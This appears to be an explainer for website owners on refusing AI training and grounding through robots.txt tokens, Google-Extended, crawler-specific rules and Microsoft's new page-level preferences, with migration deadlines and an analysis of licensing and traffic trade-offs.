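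Before that, a site owner who wanted to stay out of AI Overviews had to use Google's limits on snippets, the lines of text under a search result. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* confirms that these limits apply to AI Overviews. But avoiding AI Overviews this way also shortens or removes the site's text in ordinary results.

The Search Console control has no effect on training. Google tells site owners to use Google-Extended to limit training of the models that write answers in Search. In 2025, Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, described a narrower opt-out. He testified in court that publishers' opt-outs covered only DeepMind's work and that Google could still train its search AI products on the content, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Publisher Opt-Outs Affected Half of Google’s A.I. Training*. The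 current help page is a better guide to Google's policy than his testimony, but "limit" is weaker than "prevent", and Google also reserves the right to use excluded content to "power Google Search as a whole", for example to help its systems understand language.

Neither control affects training that has already happened. Rijo reports that Google told the CMA it could not feasibly remove content already added to its search AI models. The June decision does not require Google to remove it.

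| Choice | Training Gemini models | Grounding in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Ordinary search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared opt-out, with no rule for Google-Extended | Refused, once Google honours it | Refused, once Google honours it | No effect | No effect |
| "Disallow: /" under Google-Extended | Refused | Refused | No effect | No effect |
| "Exclude" in Search Console | No effect | No effect | Site removed | No effect |

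### OpenAI's crawlers and an unanswered question

OpenAI runs separate crawlers for different uses, each with its own name in robots.txt. WrittenlyHub's *Anthropic Now Has Three Separate Crawlers. Your Robots.txt Needs a Rethink* lists the main three. GPTBot collects pages that OpenAI may use for training. OAI-SearchBot collects pages so that ChatGPT search can find and link to them. ChatGPT-User opens a page when a user's question calls for it.

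The newspaper can therefore block only GPTBot, and ChatGPT will still be able to find the article about the pool and answer from it. The shared opt-out should not change this, since OpenAI mentions only training in its promise and says its existing crawler controls "will continue to apply and be respected."

Unlike a GPTBot block, the shared opt-out also covers the copy of the article that OAI-SearchBot collected for search.

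OpenAI had not explained by 30 October what it would do if the two rules disagreed. Search Engine Journal checked both its post and its crawler documentation that day and found no answer. The disagreement could look like this:

```
User-Agent: GPTBot
Allow: /

User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

Read literally, these groups are compatible, because they allow GPTBot to fetch every page but forbid OpenAI to train on any of them. But GPTBot exists to collect training material, so an owner who wrote "Allow" for it may well have meant to permit training. If OpenAI ranks its own token above the shared one, as Kelley's draft allows, and treats permission to crawl as permission to train, the newspaper's refusal will not stop OpenAI from training on its pages.

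The same conflict is easier for Google to resolve, because Google-Extended and the shared token both cover how content is used. Rules for GPTBot cover fetching, so OpenAI has to decide how much it can infer about an owner's wishes on training from their choice about fetching.

The opposite combination is also unclear. If the newspaper blocks GPTBot but has "Allow: /" under the shared token, GPTBot should stay away, but OpenAI could argue that it may train on copies from elsewhere. An owner who wants to refuse OpenAI should write "Disallow" under both names. The implementation details that OpenAI has promised would be the natural place to settle which instruction takes priority.

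### Anthropic's three crawlers

Anthropic divides its crawling in much the same way. In February 2026 it rewrote its help page to explain what each crawler does, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Anthropic Updates Crawler Docs* (2026).

| Crawler | What it does | What a site risks by blocking it |
|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Collects web content that could contribute to training Anthropic's models | Nothing in Claude's search, which has its own crawler |
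| Claude-User | Visits websites when a person asks Claude a question | Claude can't open the page to answer that person |
| Claude-SearchBot | Indexes content to improve Claude's search results | Less visibility and accuracy in those results, by Anthropic's own account |

Each crawler needs its own User-Agent line. A site that blocks only ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler, can still appear when Claude searches the web.

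Anthropic also offers a choice between welcoming a crawler and blocking it. The company says that it respects Crawl-delay, a line that asks a crawler to wait between requests, "where appropriate", and its help page includes this example:

```
User-Agent: ClaudeBot
Crawl-delay: 1
```

That may help a small site whose main problem is server load. The line doesn't signal an objection to training, and Google's crawlers ignore it.

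On 30 October, when Kelley warned that support across all of Anthropic's services would take some time, the help page had no entry for the shared token, so site owners could not learn from it which rule would apply if their instructions for ClaudeBot and the token differed. The best guide is probably the draft's principle that the more specific entry should take priority, since an Anthropic employee wrote the draft. Under that principle, an "Allow" for ClaudeBot may count as an exception to the shared opt-out for Anthropic.

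### Refusing training everywhere

The newspaper's general group, which keeps crawlers out of /admin/, stays at the top of the file in each of the examples that follow. If the newspaper wants to refuse AI training on every page, it adds these lines:

```
User-Agent: GPTBot
User-Agent: ClaudeBot
User-Agent: Google-Extended
User-Agent: Applebot-Extended
Disallow: /

User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
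```

Because both groups refuse the whole site, no company has to decide which one has priority.

OAI-SearchBot, Claude-SearchBot and the two crawlers that act for users are left out on purpose, so they follow the general group and may fetch the news pages. ChatGPT and Claude can therefore still find the newspaper's articles. The newspaper also stays in Google Search, AI Overviews and AI Mode, but no longer appears in Gemini's grounded answers. Once Google honours the shared token, deleting the Google-Extended line wouldn't restore the newspaper to those answers, because Google would infer the same block from the shared group.

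### Refusing everyone except one licensed company

Suppose the newspaper has sold OpenAI a licence to train on its articles and wants to refuse everyone else. It moves GPTBot into a group of its own:

```
User-Agent: GPTBot
Allow: /
Disallow: /admin/

User-Agent: ClaudeBot
User-Agent: Google-Extended
User-Agent: Applebot-Extended
Disallow: /

User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

The /admin/ line appears again because GPTBot stops following the general group once it has a group of its own. The newspaper leaves the shared refusal in place for the other companies.

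These lines let GPTBot collect the articles, but OpenAI hasn't said whether "Allow" under GPTBot outweighs the shared refusal. The licence therefore has to override the refusal, as private agreements can under Kelley's draft, according to the Polish report *Google poprze wspólny znacznik robots.txt do blokowania trenowania AI*. The newspaper would be wise to state in the contract that it prevails over anything in robots.txt, and to list the sites and folders it covers. Otherwise OpenAI might leave out articles it has paid for, or treat "Allow: /" as permission for pages outside the deal.

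If Google were the licensed company, robots.txt would be enough to express the exception. The newspaper would write "Allow: /" under Google-Extended and move GPTBot to the group with "Disallow: /". Under Mueller's rule, Google would follow the group that names Google-Extended. If the licence covered only the archive, that group would need "Disallow: /" and "Allow: /archive/". The permission would cover grounding as well as training.

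### Refusing training but keeping Gemini grounding

Many publishers would like to keep their articles out of Gemini's training and still have Gemini cite them. An obvious attempt is to refuse training under the shared token and allow Google-Extended:

```
User-Agent: Google-Extended
Allow: /

User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

Mueller seems to invite this in the post Schwartz quotes. He wrote that grounded answers in the Gemini app can include any site that explicitly allows Google-Extended, and can send visitors to it. But the same permission also covers training. Google would follow the first group, so the newspaper would have refused every participating company except Google.

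| Rule for Google-Extended, alongside the shared refusal | Training Gemini | Grounding in Gemini Apps |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refused | Refused |
| Disallow: / | Refused | Refused |
| Allow: / | Allowed | Allowed |

No row shows training refused and grounding allowed, because Google uses one name for both. Search Engine Journal reached the same conclusion from the crawler documentation of 30 October, which described no way to separate them. The Search Console control can't separate them either, because it covers only AI features in Search.

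The restriction comes from Google's design. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a site owner can refuse training and keep grounding by blocking only the training crawlers, and Microsoft is introducing separate settings for the two uses. Google also separates them in Search, where a site can block Google-Extended and remain in AI Overviews and AI Mode. That may be enough for a newspaper that mainly wants Google's AI answers to link to it.

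If it also wants to appear in the Gemini app, it can choose pages on which it minds training least. The editors might reopen their argument about the events listings, which go out of date within weeks and so lose little by being in a training collection, while a link from Gemini could bring someone to the summer fair:

```
User-Agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
Allow: /events/

User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
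Disallow: /
```

Google could then use the listings for training and grounding, but would have to exclude the rest of the site from both. For the other companies, the refusal would still cover every page, including the listings.

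## How to move a site to Microsoft's new settings

Some sites use NoArchive or NoCache tags to limit what Microsoft's AI products can do with their pages. Those limits end on 1 March 2027, and site owners have to replace them before then. The new settings offer more choice, but owners have to add one of them to individual pages. Adding a new setting to part of a site can also cancel the old tags on the rest of the site.

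### What the old tags do

NoArchive is older than AI chatbots. Search engines used to offer a stored copy of a page beside the link to it, and owners used NoArchive to ask them not to. An owner can put the value in a page's robots meta tag, a line of code that visitors don't see, or in an HTTP header, which the server sends along with the page. Google dropped NoArchive in 2024, according to *Explaining noarchive* (Rijo, 2026). The tag looks like this:

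```
<meta name="robots" content="noarchive">
```

In 2023 Microsoft began using NoArchive and a related value, NoCache, to decide what its AI could do with a page.

| Tag on the page | Answers in Copilot | Training Microsoft's models |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Microsoft may use the page | Microsoft may use the page |
| NoCache | Only the address, title and snippet | Only the address, title and snippet |
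| NoArchive | No use of the page and no link to it | No use of the page |
| Both | Same as NoCache | Same as NoCache |

The 2023 rules were for Bing Chat, which Microsoft later renamed Copilot. Bing's February 2026 guidelines gave the tags the same meaning for Copilot, according to Search Engine Journal.

Adding NoCache to a page that already has NoArchive loosens the restriction. Microsoft recommended using both tags to sites with paywalls, many of which used only NoArchive, so that people using the chatbot could find their articles. Each tag affects both training and grounding, although Digiday describes NoArchive as the old setting for training and NoCache as the one for grounding.

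An owner may not know that a site has these tags, because a developer or a publishing system may have added them years ago. Windows Central's June 2026 article *Microsoft finally realizes not everyone wants Copilot AI in Bing Search* (Okemwa, 2026) had a NoArchive tag addressed to Bingbot, Bing's crawler, so Copilot was not supposed to use the article.

An owner can find the tags by opening one page of each type (an article, a section front, a photo gallery), viewing its source code and searching for "noarchive" and "nocache". The tag may be addressed to "robots" or to "bingbot". HTTP headers don't appear in the source code but are visible in the network panel of a browser's developer tools.

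### The new training preference

Microsoft will read the shared group in robots.txt as a site's preference on training. An owner can also set a different preference for a single page with a meta tag or an HTTP header, and Microsoft will follow that setting for the page, Search Engine Journal reports.

This helps when a robots.txt rule covers too much. For example, if the newspaper allows training on its press kit but a freelance writer objects to the use of an essay there, the newspaper can refuse training on the essay's page without moving it to another folder.

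A page-level "Allow" also overrides robots.txt, so Microsoft can train on that page even if robots.txt refuses training for the whole site. An "Allow" left in a page template by mistake could therefore undo the refusal on every page that uses the template. The other three companies have promised to follow only the shared group, so an owner shouldn't expect a page-level refusal to affect them.

### The new grounding preference

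Owners can set the grounding preference only on individual pages. It has three values.

| Value | Copilot and Bing's AI Mode | Web IQ | Bing search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow (the default) | May use the page | May use the page | No effect |
| DisallowExtended | May use the page | May not use the page | No effect |
| Disallow | May not use the page | May not use the page | No effect |

Bing's AI Mode is a separate product from the Google feature of the same name. Microsoft sells Web IQ to other businesses so that their chatbots and AI agents can ground their answers in web pages. Customers must register each application that will use the service, and Microsoft must approve it.

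"DisallowExtended" is milder than "Disallow". An owner who picks it because it sounds stricter will leave the site available to Copilot.

The choice between Allow and DisallowExtended has become more important since the October announcement. On 19 November, *Microsoft gibt die Agenten-Suche Web IQ für Azure-Kunden frei* (Dobler, 2026) reported that Microsoft had opened Web IQ to all customers of Azure, its cloud platform. With Allow, the newspaper's report on the swimming pool could be used in answers in products its editors have never heard of. Publishers that hope to charge for such use have another reason to choose DisallowExtended, because businesses may be less willing to pay a publisher for articles they can already get through Web IQ.

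None of the new values replaces NoCache. With NoCache, an owner could let Copilot link to an article but use only its title and snippet. The new values determine which products may use a page, but not how much of it they may use. If a site with a paywall chooses Allow and lets Bingbot read its full articles, Copilot may be able to answer from text that readers would otherwise have to pay for.

Owners should copy the new tags exactly from Microsoft's documentation. They also need to let Bingbot fetch the pages, because it can't read a tag on a page that robots.txt blocks.

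### Bing rankings and visibility in AI answers

None of these choices affects a site's ranking in Bing, according to Schwartz. A site that refuses training, grounding or both can still appear in ordinary search results, though Mynavi News, a Japanese outlet, notes that a listing isn't guaranteed.

Digiday quotes Microsoft's warning to owners who refuse grounding that "you will see reduced brand visibility in AI experiences". A site that chooses Disallow no longer appears in answers from Copilot and Bing's AI Mode. With DisallowExtended, it loses only whatever exposure it would have had through Web IQ's customers.

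Press reports differ on whether refusing training can also make a publisher less visible in AI services. InfoCom's *Εκπαίδευση AI* (2026), a Greek report, says both Microsoft and Google warned that it could. That is right for Google, which ties the shared opt-out to grounding in Gemini. Microsoft has separate settings for training and grounding, and the sentence Digiday quotes is about grounding.

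In May Nikhil Kolar, who runs Microsoft's products for publishers, urged publishers not to block AI crawlers and said that sites that do "get no discovery". AdExchanger's *Microsoft To Publishers* (2026) calls the advice "clearly self-serving", because Microsoft needs publishers' content for its own AI products. The warning about visibility is still believable, since Copilot can't cite a page it isn't allowed to use. But neither the warning nor Kolar's advice includes an estimate of how many readers those citations would bring the newspaper.

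### The four dates

| Date | What Microsoft will do | What the owner should do |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | Open a temporary grounding control in Bing Webmaster Tools | Keep the old tags in place until then, and use the control if the site should stay out of grounding |
| 1 February 2027 | Start to honour the new preferences as it crawls | Have the new settings ready on every page that needs them |
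| 1 March 2027 | Stop treating NoArchive and NoCache as limits on training and grounding | Finish the move before this date |
| 30 September 2027 | End the temporary grounding preferences | Check that Bingbot has revisited the pages that refuse grounding |

Bing Webmaster Tools is Microsoft's free service for site owners. An owner without an account should create one and verify the site before 15 December.

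Only sites that still use NoArchive or NoCache on that day will get the temporary control. An owner who deletes the old tags early, on 10 December, will lose access to it.

Microsoft is offering the control because it can't revisit every page at once. It will start reading the new preferences on 1 February and stop following the old tags on 1 March, which leaves only 28 days. A large site may have thousands of old articles that Bingbot doesn't visit in that time. The temporary preference, which doesn't cover training, lets the owner keep refusing grounding on those pages for up to seven more months.

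In its 2023 post, Microsoft promised site owners "reasonable time" to move to future standards. They have had four months' notice of the March deadline. That is plenty for a site with one page template, but it leaves less time to spare for a publisher with dozens of templates and a long archive.

### How a new setting can cancel the old tags

Once Microsoft detects either new preference on a site, it will ignore every NoArchive and NoCache tag on that site. Sasson warns that converting a few templates early will remove the old protection from all the other pages.

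The newspaper might add "Disallow" for grounding to its news articles on 3 February and plan to update its archive the following week. Once Bingbot reads one of the new tags, Microsoft will stop following NoArchive on the archive pages too. Copilot could then answer from those older articles weeks before 1 March.

The shared group in robots.txt may have the same effect, because it is one of the two new preferences. It opts the site out of training but doesn't cover grounding. If a site has the group in robots.txt and only NoArchive on its pages, Microsoft could read the group in February, ignore the NoArchive tags and treat grounding as allowed.

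Sasson advises owners to add the shared group now, but also to convert all their old tags before setting any new preference. A site that wants to stay out of Copilot can do both only if detection starts on 1 February, with the rest of the new system, and its pages are ready by then. Microsoft's timetable most likely means that detection will start on that date. The safest course is to use the temporary control as soon as it opens and put the grounding tag on every page before the end of January. If that isn't possible, the owner can leave out the shared group and rely on the company-specific groups until the pages are ready.

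### Example: no training, but citations in Copilot

Suppose the newspaper added NoArchive to all its pages in 2024. Microsoft doesn't train on the newspaper's article about the swimming pool, but Copilot can't cite it either. The editors now want the citations but still want to refuse training.

**In December**, the newspaper keeps the NoArchive tag. Deleting it would let Copilot cite the article but also let Microsoft train on it, because Microsoft won't follow the shared refusal until February. If the editors can't wait, they can replace NoArchive with NoCache. Copilot could then link to the article and show its title and snippet, and Microsoft could train on those but not on the full text. The temporary control is for sites that want to stay out of grounding, so the newspaper doesn't need it.

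In January, someone checks that the shared group in the live robots.txt file opts the whole site out of training. They also check that no page template contains a training preference that would override the opt-out.

From **1 February**, Microsoft reads the refusal when it crawls the site and stops following NoArchive. Grounding returns to its default, Allow, without the newspaper having to add a grounding tag to any page. Copilot may then cite the article about the pool, but Microsoft may not train on it.

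If the editors also want to keep their articles out of Web IQ, they need to add the DisallowExtended tag to every page template, including the archive template, because any page without the tag stays open to Web IQ.

After 1 March, the newspaper can delete NoArchive but doesn't have to. Microsoft is retiring the tag only for training and grounding, and another search engine may still use it to decide whether to show a stored copy.

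### What happens to a site that does nothing

Nothing changes for a site that has never used NoArchive or NoCache. Microsoft may already use its pages for training and grounding, and will continue until the owner refuses.

A site that has the old tags but not the new settings will lose its protection on 1 March. Microsoft will then be free to train on its pages and to use them in Copilot, Bing's AI Mode and Web IQ. The site and its tags will look the same to the owner. InfoCom notes that the owner can refuse again later, but only for future training.

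If the owner uses the temporary control and then forgets to move the site to the new settings, the site will stay out of grounding until 30 September, but its refusal of training will still end on 1 March.

### Pages that Microsoft has not revisited by 1 March

Microsoft may treat a page as open to grounding even if its owner added the tag refusing it on time. Suppose the newspaper wants to refuse grounding as well as training, and puts the new tag on a 2009 article in January. If Bingbot doesn't return to the article until May, Microsoft won't know about the tag before then. According to Search Engine Journal's account of Microsoft's FAQ, the article will default to allowing grounding from 1 March until Microsoft recrawls it, unless the newspaper has recorded a temporary preference.

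The timing is less clear for training. "As it crawls" could mean that Microsoft applies the refusal in robots.txt to every page as soon as it reads the file, or to each page only when Bingbot next visits it. Owners can't use the temporary control to cover this possible delay, but they can try to get Bingbot to visit sooner. They can submit lists of addresses through Bing Webmaster Tools or report changed pages through IndexNow, a system for notifying search engines of updates. Neither method guarantees a visit, so it makes sense to submit the most valuable pages first, from 1 February onwards, and then check the server logs for Bingbot's visits.

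## How to decide whether to refuse training

For most sites, refusing training has little downside outside Google's Gemini app, but it achieves little unless many other sites refuse too. The right choice depends largely on how a site makes money. A large news publisher may hope to sell licences to AI companies. A small specialist site, such as one person's guide to repairing clocks, depends on search engines to send visitors who see its advertisements. A bicycle maker earns nothing directly from its web pages, but wants chatbots to have information about its bicycles and recommend them.

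### What the companies said about visibility

Two news reports on whether opting out of training reduces a publisher's visibility in AI apps don't quite match the companies' posts. AFP reported in The Straits Times that Microsoft and Google both said opting out could make a publisher's content less likely to appear in those apps. Digiday reported that only Microsoft had explicitly addressed visibility, and that Microsoft's warning was about grounding.

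Microsoft's warning of "reduced brand visibility" applied to sites that refuse grounding, so AFP was wrong to extend it to sites that refuse training. But AFP was right that refusing training can reduce a site's visibility at Google, which Digiday overlooked. In the post that Schwartz quotes, Mueller says sites can "receive clicks" from Gemini's grounded answers if they explicitly allow Google-Extended, so a site that refuses training gives up those clicks.

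Mueller gave no figure for the clicks, but links in AI answers generally bring few visitors. Ulrike Langer, a journalist who writes a newsletter on AI in the media, cites 2025 data from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI crawlers. Click-through rates had fallen to 0.27% for sites without licensing deals and 1.33% for sites with them. At 0.27%, a link has to appear about 370 times to bring one visitor. Gemini's rate may differ. The clock guide needs the visit because its advertisements are on the page, while the bicycle maker can gain a customer from the mention alone.

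### What happened to publishers that blocked AI crawlers

*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) provides the most careful evidence on lost visitors. The researchers, from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School, released it in December 2025 and revised it in April 2026. They followed 30 newspaper websites, most of them very large, with a median of about 3.6 million visits a day. Archived copies of robots.txt showed that 24 of the sites had at some point disallowed at least one AI crawler, mostly from mid-2023 onwards.

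For each site that blocked, Zhao and Berman measured how weekly visits changed from the week before the block. They then subtracted the change over the same weeks at sites that hadn't blocked by then. The subtraction removes anything that affected all the newspapers alike, such as a slow month for news. They repeated the calculation with three sources of traffic data, and these are the average effects over the six weeks after a block:

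| Traffic data | What it covers | Change in visits | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | Estimated visits worldwide | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush | Estimated visits, with a filter for bots | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore | Desktop browsing by a panel of US households | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

The Comscore figure matters most to a publisher because the panel records only people, while a drop in the other two figures could partly reflect fewer crawler visits. But the Comscore interval includes zero, so the panel doesn't establish that blocking reduced human traffic. Two alternative methods put the loss in the panel at about 2%, which is also indistinguishable from zero, and at about 6%, which is distinguishable from zero.

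Langer reported in February 2026 that publishers who blocked AI crawlers had lost 14% of their human visitors, a figure from the December version of the study. The revised estimate, which is the one to quote, is about half as large and much less certain.

Zhao and Berman tested other explanations. Sites that had recently lost traffic were no more likely to block. Of the 24 sites, 19 changed nothing else in robots.txt around the time of the block, and the other five made small changes that did not affect the main search crawlers. When the researchers replaced the real blocking dates with random ones, none of 50 attempts produced as large a fall.

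The result is still a weak guide for most owners. The loss was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. In a wider sample of 500 news sites, it appeared only among the top 50. The estimate for sites ranked 51 to 100 was about half as large and could have been due to chance, and the estimate for sites ranked 101 to 500 was slightly above zero. The main analysis stops before Google introduced AI Overviews in May 2024, so it covers a period when few people got their news from AI answers.

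The cause is uncertain too. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocked publishers less often, so fewer people thought to visit them, but they didn't count mentions. Training probably doesn't explain a fall within six weeks, because a block can't remove a newspaper's articles from a finished model, and a new model takes far longer to build and release. If blocking did cause the loss, it probably did so by stopping chatbots from looking up the publishers' pages when answering questions.

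### Why a training preference should cost less than a block

Zhao and Berman counted a site as blocking if it had a rule against at least one of a long list of AI crawlers and controls. Some of these collect training data, but others, such as Perplexity's, find pages to use in answers. Blocking an answer crawler removes a site from that company's answers. If a site only states a preference about training, it still lets the crawlers in, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft can keep using its pages to answer questions.

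The study's 7% is therefore more a pessimistic estimate of the shared opt-out's effect than a forecast. It applies best to Google, which ties training to grounding. Nobody can measure the opt-out's actual effect until the companies honour it.

Newer evidence is thin and comes mostly from people with a commercial interest. At the AdExchanger conference where he advised publishers against blocking AI crawlers, Kolar of Microsoft said that four out of five websites already blocked them. Jonathan Roberts, chief innovation officer of the magazine publisher People Inc., said there that his company lets in 38 crawlers and blocks more than 30,000 a day. People Inc. has still made deals with OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, so blocking evidently doesn't end a publisher's dealings with AI companies, at least when the publisher is that large.

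An owner who refuses training and then sees the site's total traffic fall may wrongly blame the refusal. Langer cites Reuters Institute data showing that visits from Google search to 2,500 sites fell by a third in the year to November 2025. During such a decline, almost any change to robots.txt would seem to have driven readers away.

The AI Performance dashboard in Bing Webmaster Tools offers a narrower measure, a count of how often Copilot and Bing's AI answers cite a site. Search Engine Journal's *Bing Rolls Out AI Citation Share In Webmaster Tools* describes a way to compare two periods and a newer figure, the site's percentage of all citations for a given query. An owner can record both figures in January, before Microsoft starts to honour the shared opt-out. Refusing training shouldn't reduce them. If they fall sharply in February, the owner should check whether someone has put a grounding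 restriction in a page template.

### What refusal is worth in licensing talks

Refusing training gives a publisher something to sell only if AI companies want to buy training rights, and Digiday describes the use of content at the moment a model responds as the core of most recent deals. Developers using Microsoft's marketplace, which opened in February, license content for "specific grounding scenarios" and pay based on the value delivered, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Publisher Content Marketplace* (2026). Google is running a pilot that pays when a site's content "contributes significantly" to an answer in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode. Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models* adds that Google alone judges what counts and has not published its criteria.

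Publishers can sell articles for grounding more easily than for training. An AI company can count how often an article helped to answer a question, and it needs new articles whenever the news changes. It can't easily trace what a single article contributed to a trained model, and it doesn't need the article again after training.

A publisher that uses only the shared opt-out therefore withholds its work from training, which fewer companies are paying for, while most of them can still use it for grounding, the more valuable use, for free. To bargain over grounding, the publisher has to refuse it at Microsoft, block OpenAI's and Anthropic's search crawlers, and accept fewer citations in the meantime. At Google, the shared opt-out's effect on Gemini might give the publisher leverage, but it could also stop the publisher from earning anything from Gemini's answers under the pilot.

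Refusing training still gives a publisher some bargaining power. AI companies have little reason to buy a right that a site gives away, so a publisher that hopes to sell training rights should not permit training now. FT Strategies' *Robots.txt as strategic intent* notes that robots.txt is also a dated, public record of a publisher's position, which could serve as evidence before a regulator and so help in negotiations. The legal reasons to refuse may eventually matter more than the commercial ones.

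Roberts goes further and advises publishers to block every crawler first, then decide which to let in, because this strengthens their position in negotiations. He concedes that most sites would have little bargaining power even then. The shared opt-out creates no obstacle comparable to blocking, and publishers' own accounts suggest that obstacles influence AI companies more than stated wishes do. In Digiday's *Media Briefing* of October 2025, publishers said AI companies had become more open to discussing payment for grounding since July, when Cloudflare made it possible to block AI crawlers by default.

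Brooke Hartley Moy, whose company Infactory helps publishers sell access to their archives, was more hopeful in the same briefing. She said model performance had plateaued and developers would need publishers as partners to improve it. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a publisher shouldn't count on developers running out of other ways to improve them.

The money has also gone mainly to a few large suppliers. Langer estimates that Associated Press, Reuters and AFP together earn $65 million a year from news feeds for AI companies. TollBit had signed up more than 3,000 publishers by January 2026 but had produced no revenue for them, and payments from ProRata, a similar venture with more than 700 publishers, had been "minimal at best". The local newspaper should not count on licensing income in next year's budget.

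### Why the benefit depends on how many sites refuse

One site's refusal will hardly change a model. The local newspaper might have 20,000 articles of 600 words each, or 12 million words. That is about one word in every 830,000 in a training collection of 10 trillion words. A model trained without those articles would write just as well. Its answers about the town might be a little less complete, but the council's website, a regional newspaper and residents' posts cover many of the same events.

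The clock guide could make more difference to a model's answers about clocks. If it has the only good explanation of how to repair a rare movement, a model trained without it may give bad advice on that repair. But few customers would notice, so the AI company would have little reason to pay for the guide.

If nearly every local newspaper refused, developers would lose most of the original reporting on thousands of towns. They would then have to buy it, manage without new material or ignore the refusals. News publishers are the group most likely to refuse in such large numbers. Zhao and Berman found that about three quarters of their main sample had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some time. Fewer than 60% of the 500 largest news sites blocked AI crawlers, and fewer than 10% of the top retailers did. A retailer that refused would therefore be one of few, and developers would still have plenty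 of similar pages.

Langer describes publishers as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by staying out of a joint effort that would benefit them all. A newspaper that withdraws from Gemini's answers alone bears the loss from doing so, and Gemini may cite a rival instead. If enough refusals eventually force Google to pay for news, the rival can sell its articles too.

The dilemma is much milder for training alone. A publisher can refuse training at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft without losing its place in their answers, so it risks little even if no other publisher refuses. The dilemma returns with Google, which ties training to grounding. Each publisher then has a reason to make an exception for Google, and if most did, Google would have training material that they refuse to its competitors.

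The shared token may also lead more publishers to refuse training, because a trade association can recommend the same two lines to every member, and a publishing software company could offer them as a single setting.

### What refusal cannot take back

Refusal applies only to future training, not to content a company has already collected or models it has already trained. If the newspaper adds the shared group in January 2027, a model from 2025 keeps whatever it learned from the newspaper's articles, and that model may stay in use for years.

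It is less clear whether the opt-out applies when a company trains a new model on an old copy. AFP's summary of Microsoft's post says the setting applies to "future training", which could include this case. But TechRadar reports that the instruction does not affect content already collected, and owners should plan on that basis. The difficulty is partly technical. A document published by the RFC Editor, which issues the internet's technical specifications, notes that a preference is visible when a crawler fetches a page, but the data is often used later in a process separate from the crawler.

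If a publisher has a long online archive, AI companies have probably already collected much of it for training. Refusing mainly protects what the publisher publishes from now on. The earlier collection weakens its bargaining position when it sells the archive for training, but not when it sells future articles.

Refusing is also easier to reverse than allowing. A publisher that refuses in January can switch "Disallow" to "Allow" in June, and has missed only the training in between. If it allows training in January, it can't take back in June what companies have already used. A publisher that can't decide should probably refuse first. The bicycle maker faces the opposite risk, because a model trained during those months might have no information about its new bicycle for as long as people use that model.

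### Conditions that favour each choice

| Choice | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|
| Refuse training everywhere | The site earns money from its content, and Gemini sends it few visitors |
| Refuse training except at Google | Gemini sends visitors whom the site can't afford to lose, and the owner minds Google's training less than losing them |
| Refuse training and grounding | The publisher has a realistic buyer for grounding and can bear the lost visibility during the talks |
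| Allow training | The site earns money when people know about its owner, products or services |

A large news publisher with licensing prospects should normally refuse training everywhere. Its harder decision is whether to allow grounding. Allowing it weakens the publisher's position if it is negotiating with Microsoft, but a publisher without a buyer that refuses grounding loses citations and gets nothing in return. Some publishers also make money from being visible. Future, which owns TechRadar, sells brands help with appearing in chatbots' answers, and its search director calls ChatGPT "a visibility channel rather than a traffic source". Such a business needs to allow grounding, but it can still refuse training at every company that separates the two.

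The clock guide's owner can refuse without endangering the site's main source of visitors, because Google doesn't use Google-Extended to rank pages in Search. Zhao and Berman's results for smaller sites also show no sign of a loss, though none of those sites was as small as this one is likely to be. The owner should check the site's analytics for visits from Gemini. If there are almost none, the site will lose nothing noticeable by refusing. If there are many, an exception for Google is reasonable.

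The answer changes if the guide's owner earns a living from repairs or consulting. The search consultant Marie Haynes, in *Should you use Google-Extended in robots.txt*, explains why she leaves her site open: "I monetize the trust my writing builds, not the writing itself". She thinks most sites should do the same. Her advice is good for a consultant whose readers may become clients, but less good for a site paid by the page view, because people have one less reason to visit once a model has learned to explain the repair.

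The bicycle maker should usually allow both training and grounding. Grounding gives a chatbot current prices and models, while training can give it information about the brand to use when it answers without searching. The law firm Pinsent Masons warns that brands risk losing sales if AI recommendations leave them out. It cites a McKinsey estimate that $750 billion of search revenue a year could pass through AI search by 2028, but that projection covers the whole market and can't be used to work out how much one manufacturer would lose by refusing.

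A company that also sells repair manuals or market research can refuse training on those folders and allow it on its product pages. Roberts noted that a large retailer such as Walmart might want to block crawlers by default to stop competitors from building databases of its products. The shared opt-out doesn't stop competitors from doing this. A company that wants chatbots to know its products should also search its robots.txt for rules against GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Google-Extended. A developer may have added them in 2023, and they will still apply even if the new group allows training.

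## Whether the instruction will become the standard

The four companies will probably keep supporting Kelley's token whether or not the IETF approves it, because none of them made its promise conditional on approval. It is less certain that the token's exact meaning will stay the same or that other companies will adopt it. No other way of writing "no training" has comparable support, so a site owner needs the token and can treat the others as optional.

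### From a draft to a standard

The IETF does not vote on its standards. A working group moves a document forward when its chairs judge that there is "rough consensus", meaning broad agreement after members have dealt with the objections. The main stages are these:

| Stage | What happens | Documents at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Individual draft | Someone submits a proposal | Kelley's draft |
| Adopted draft | A working group agrees to develop the proposal as its own | AIPREF's vocabulary draft and attachment draft |
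| Last call | The chairs ask the group whether the text is finished | None from AIPREF |
| IESG review | The IETF's steering group decides whether to approve the text | None from AIPREF |
| Published standard | The RFC Editor issues it with a permanent number | RFC 9309, the rules for robots.txt |

The first stage is very easy to reach. Alissa Cooper (2026) writes in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that people submit more than 1,000 individual drafts a year. Cooper, a former IETF chair, now runs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which studies technology policy.

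A draft's file name shows whether a group has adopted it. AIPREF has not yet adopted Kelley's draft, which is still called "draft-kelley-aipref-training-preference-signal"; the names of the group's drafts begin with "draft-ietf-aipref". The IETF's status page lists both of the group's drafts as intended for the standards track, but Kelley has not yet entered an intended status for the other draft.

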